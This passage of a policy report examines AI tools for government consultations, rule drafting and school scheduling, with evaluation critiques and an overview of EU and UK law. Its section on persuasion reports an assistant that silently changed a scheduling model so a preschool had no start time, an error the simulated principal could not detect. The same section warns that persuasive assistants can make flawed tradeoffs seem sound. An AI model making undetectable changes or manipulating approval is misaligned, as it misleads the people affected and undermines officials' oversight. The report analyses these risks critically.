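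The evaluation measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly and falls when either set contains labels the other lacks. If Consult labels a response with themes A and B and a reviewer labels it with A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator for AI concluded that the tool was at least as good as people.

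However, every reviewer started from Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. Two people who correct the same draft separately usually differ more from each other than either does from the draft, so this comparison would make even a mediocre tool look good. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses. If two reviewers did this independently, both would leave a given response unchanged only 53% of the time, and otherwise they would match only if they made the same correction.

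The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.93 when reviewers saw the tool's labels first, but 0.75 when people and the tool worked separately. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the labels may not explain the whole gap. Where the department could compare the tool with pairs of people, the tool agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

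There is much less evidence on using AI to draft rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel wanted complete drafts ready for review within 30 days and told staff, "We want good enough." One employee recalled a demonstration in which Gemini produced a document that appeared to lack the text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. ProPublica did not describe any test of the drafts' quality.

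Other tools help officials find or read evidence. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a research tool from the British charity Nesta that 40 people at the health department have tried. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) analyzed 63 United Nations documents with four AI methods and found no technical criterion for choosing between them, so officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight themselves.

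### An experiment with 3,488 conversations

In April 2026, Drossman and colleagues published an experiment with AI assistants that, unlike these tools, search for the best policy. The experiment used a simplified version of San Francisco's school scheduling problem, with ten schools and three start times, which allow 59,049 schedules. The assistant's first proposal balanced spreading students evenly across the start times, to save on buses, against changing the current times as little as possible.

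A second language model played a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator with hidden preferences. One simulated parent had a child at a preschool and wanted it to start early. The parent's preferences took the form of points:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The preschool starts at 7:50 | 0.252 |
| The preschool starts at 8:40 | 0.126 |
| The preschool starts at 9:30 | 0 |
| Start times change by less than 11.5 minutes on average | 0.416 |
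| Fewer than 2,500 students start at the same time | 0.332 |

No schedule could earn all the points. The best possible score was 0.748, for a schedule that met both district-wide goals and started the preschool at 9:30. The simulated parent had to keep the points secret and react as a real parent might, for example by saying that a later start would be hard for the family.

The researchers created 109 sets of preferences. For each set, they varied whether the simulated person spoke vaguely or precisely and how much feedback the person got about each schedule. This produced 436 simulated people, each of whom talked to eight assistants, for a total of 3,488 conversations. The most capable assistant produced these results:

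| Type of exchange | Found the person's best schedule | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| None (the first proposal) | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One message that tried to share everything, and one reply | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Full conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

The paper's introduction treats the two single-exchange tests as one and gives 17% for both. Conversation helped partly because the simulated people mentioned some concerns only after seeing a schedule. One might ask for a later start, then object to crowding when the new schedule had too many students starting at once.

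The assistant's design also mattered. A general chatbot with no information about the district found the best schedule 31% of the time. The most capable assistant had the district's data and could change the scheduling model in only four ways: fix or forbid a school's start time, change a weight, cap one of the aims, or remove a condition. Most tests used GPT-4.1, now well out of date. With GPT-5, the general chatbot's success rate rose to 45%, while the most capable assistant's stayed at about 63%.

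Unlike real people, the simulated people had a scoring tool that told them when they had reached their best schedule. Each also spoke to the assistant alone. The researchers gave them preferences that led to many different ideal schedules, but a district can adopt only one. The preschool parent gave up an early start only because the hidden points made the district's goals worth more. Nobody had to accept a worse schedule for someone else's benefit, as Boston asked parents of young children to do. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can help one person work out what they want, but it didn't test whether an assistant can settle a dispute between people.

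### Lessons from system flaws

Developers should test a system on the inputs it will get in use. England's exam regulator tested its model with rankings based on real exam marks, but teachers had to supply the rankings in 2020. Amsterdam trained its model on records in which about half the people had a problem, then applied it to people who mostly didn't. Developers of a tool for summarizing consultations should test it on real responses, including confused and off-topic ones.

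A pilot should compare the new system with the existing process on the same cases, without showing the system's answers to the people doing the work. The transport department's separate labeling did this, but Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot did not. An agency that wants to draft rules with AI could have its staff and the AI each draft the same rule, then ask lawyers to grade both drafts without knowing which is which.

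The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* recommends checking the quality of individual results and setting clear grounds for appeal. Where staff can't check every result, they can start with those that differ most from a person's judgment, as England's exam boards could have done.

Appeals are necessary, but Robodebt showed that they may correct few errors. Stewart's study of legal challenges suggests that people also need evidence to support their appeals. An agency that uses AI should therefore record what the system recommended and why officials followed it, and show that record to the person affected.

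Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from systems that lacked them. It is clear what went wrong, but not how much each safeguard would have helped.

### Lessons from omitted costs

Governments should ask people directly what they would lose, which Boston's survey didn't do. Asking about childcare, jobs and siblings' schedules might have revealed the disruption that ended the plan.

AI could help find losses that affect few people. The Department for Transport says its guidance recommends that analysts draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of respondents mention a particular loss, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. A tool that reads every response avoids this sampling error, and the department's tool also keeps a separate list of rare themes. But without human help, the department's tool found only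 about three-quarters of the themes that people had identified.

Rare losses can also disappear when officials summarize the results. When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult ranked themes in the right order, it excluded themes that appeared in less than 5% of responses, because small differences in count could change their rank a lot. That is reasonable for testing a ranking, but in a consultation with 100,000 responses, a theme just below the cutoff would appear in almost 5,000 of them. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every summary determines what disappears. It calls for summaries that preserve disagreement, can be traced to the original responses and can be challenged by the people they represent.

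The objective should also penalize change itself. San Francisco's schedule aimed to limit change and has lasted, but it had other advantages over Boston's. A government can still measure change badly. The AI assistants in the experiment used the average change per school, so moving one school by two hours counted the same as moving ten schools by 12 minutes each. A school with five bus riders also counted as much as one with 1,851.

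Finally, governments should show households their own results before officials vote. Boston's committee approved its policy the day before families saw what it meant for their schools. England's housing proposal came closer, because anyone could calculate their council's number while the government was still consulting. The proposal still failed, but before any council had to plan for it. None of the reversed systems showed individual households their results before the decision, so these cases can't show whether a preview would have prevented a revolt or only started it earlier.

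### Lessons from rejected tradeoffs

If the public objects to the tradeoff itself, officials can **publish the tradeoff curve** so that people can compare alternatives, whereas better data won't help. Boston announced a single schedule, and the Boston Globe's interactive simulation came later. An AI assistant could explain the limits of each choice in plain language. In the experiment, one simulated principal wanted a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere. The assistant replied that with a 9:30 start, the average change could not fall below 16 minutes, and suggested compromises. This approach is promising, but the experiment didn't test it on residents who had something to lose.

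**Phasing in a change** gives people time to adjust. England returned to its earlier grading standards in two steps, and San Francisco gave its K–8 schools an extra year to move their middle grades. Both changes lasted, but neither government tried a sudden change for comparison. Phasing in also delays the benefits. The Boston proposal to limit changes to an hour a year would have made some high school students wait longer for a healthier start time.

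**Compensation** can make a tradeoff easier to accept because the winners' gains help cover the losers' costs. One Boston parent found that after-school care for two children cost about $700 a month, or $3,500 per child over a ten-month school year. If the district had saved the full $18 million researchers forecast, it could have paid for care for about 5,100 children at that price. But it had promised to put the savings into classrooms, so compensating families would have broken that promise. The Boston case can't show whether families would have accepted such an offer.

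**A legitimate vote** needs to come after people have seen the actual plan, and the voters must be able to reject it. Boston's vote came too early, and Amsterdam went ahead after its Participation Council said no. San Francisco's board voted on a concrete choice in October 2026 but picked the option with less support from parents. Even a fair vote can leave a minority worse off, so officials may still need to compensate that minority or limit how much any one group can lose.

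People can also more realistically vote no when they have an acceptable alternative, as they did in Boston. A government that wants an honest answer should prepare an alternative before the vote.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including grading students, assigning them to schools and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Public bodies will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before using it.

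Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

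| Rules in the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new high-risk systems in education and benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for public authorities' older high-risk systems | August 2, 2030 |

A city that launched a model like Rotterdam's today could therefore run it for more than three years before these duties applied, as long as it didn't redesign the model.

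The July amendments make testing easier. Developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias when this is strictly necessary and they protect the data, though the amendment doesn't require them to check. The text on EUR-Lex also allows them to test high-risk systems in real conditions before launch, with the public bodies that plan to use them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually ask for human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it, so having a caseworker make the final decision doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still going through the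 legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Britain has relaxed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but keeps people's rights to an explanation, to human review and to challenge the result.

British government policy also requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with people. DSIT's *Consult*, the record for the consultation tool, correctly states that the tool "does not make any policy decisions", but a summary of public opinion can still influence the officials who do.

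These laws mostly address system flaws. Boston's school schedule would probably not have counted as high-risk under the AI Act, because it didn't grade students, assign them to schools or decide anyone's benefits. It also didn't make the kind of individual decisions about families that the GDPR restricts. Dealing with omitted costs and rejected tradeoffs is usually up to politicians.

### Persuading people to accept a flawed plan

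An assistant that argues well could make a flawed plan as acceptable as a sound one. Drossman and colleagues told the simulated people that they were helping to assess how persuasive the assistant was, including whether it could "justify tradeoffs in a way that feels reasonable and grounded", but a bad tradeoff can also feel reasonable and grounded.

In one conversation, an assistant that wrote its own code offered to leave some schools without a start time, to show a simulated middle school principal how limited the options were. The principal agreed, and the assistant changed the model so that a preschool no longer needed a start time. The principal had no way to detect the error. The assistant limited to four operations could not have made it, because none of them lets a school go without a start time.

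Persuasion could not inflate the experiment's 65% success rate, because the researchers scored each schedule against the person's hidden preferences. Real officials would see only whether people approved. Suppose 60% of residents approve a sound plan after talking to an assistant and 20% approve a flawed one, so approval is useful evidence that a plan is sound. If a more persuasive assistant raised approval of the flawed plan to 55%, approval would be almost no help in judging which plan is better.

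A government could measure this problem before relying on an assistant. It could recruit volunteers, have the assistant defend a plan that officials know is worse, and afterward tell the volunteers that it was worse. If the worse plan gets about as much approval as the better one, officials should ignore the approval figures and have independent experts check the plan.

The danger is greatest when people can't see their losses. Parents persuaded to accept a 7:15 start would learn on the first morning what it meant, but a welfare applicant might never learn that a model treated people like them more harshly. The AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an assistant that gives accurate but one-sided arguments would probably be legal.

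In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think people should hand some authority to superintelligent AI, while Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly argued for keeping people in control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected surrendering human free will and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).
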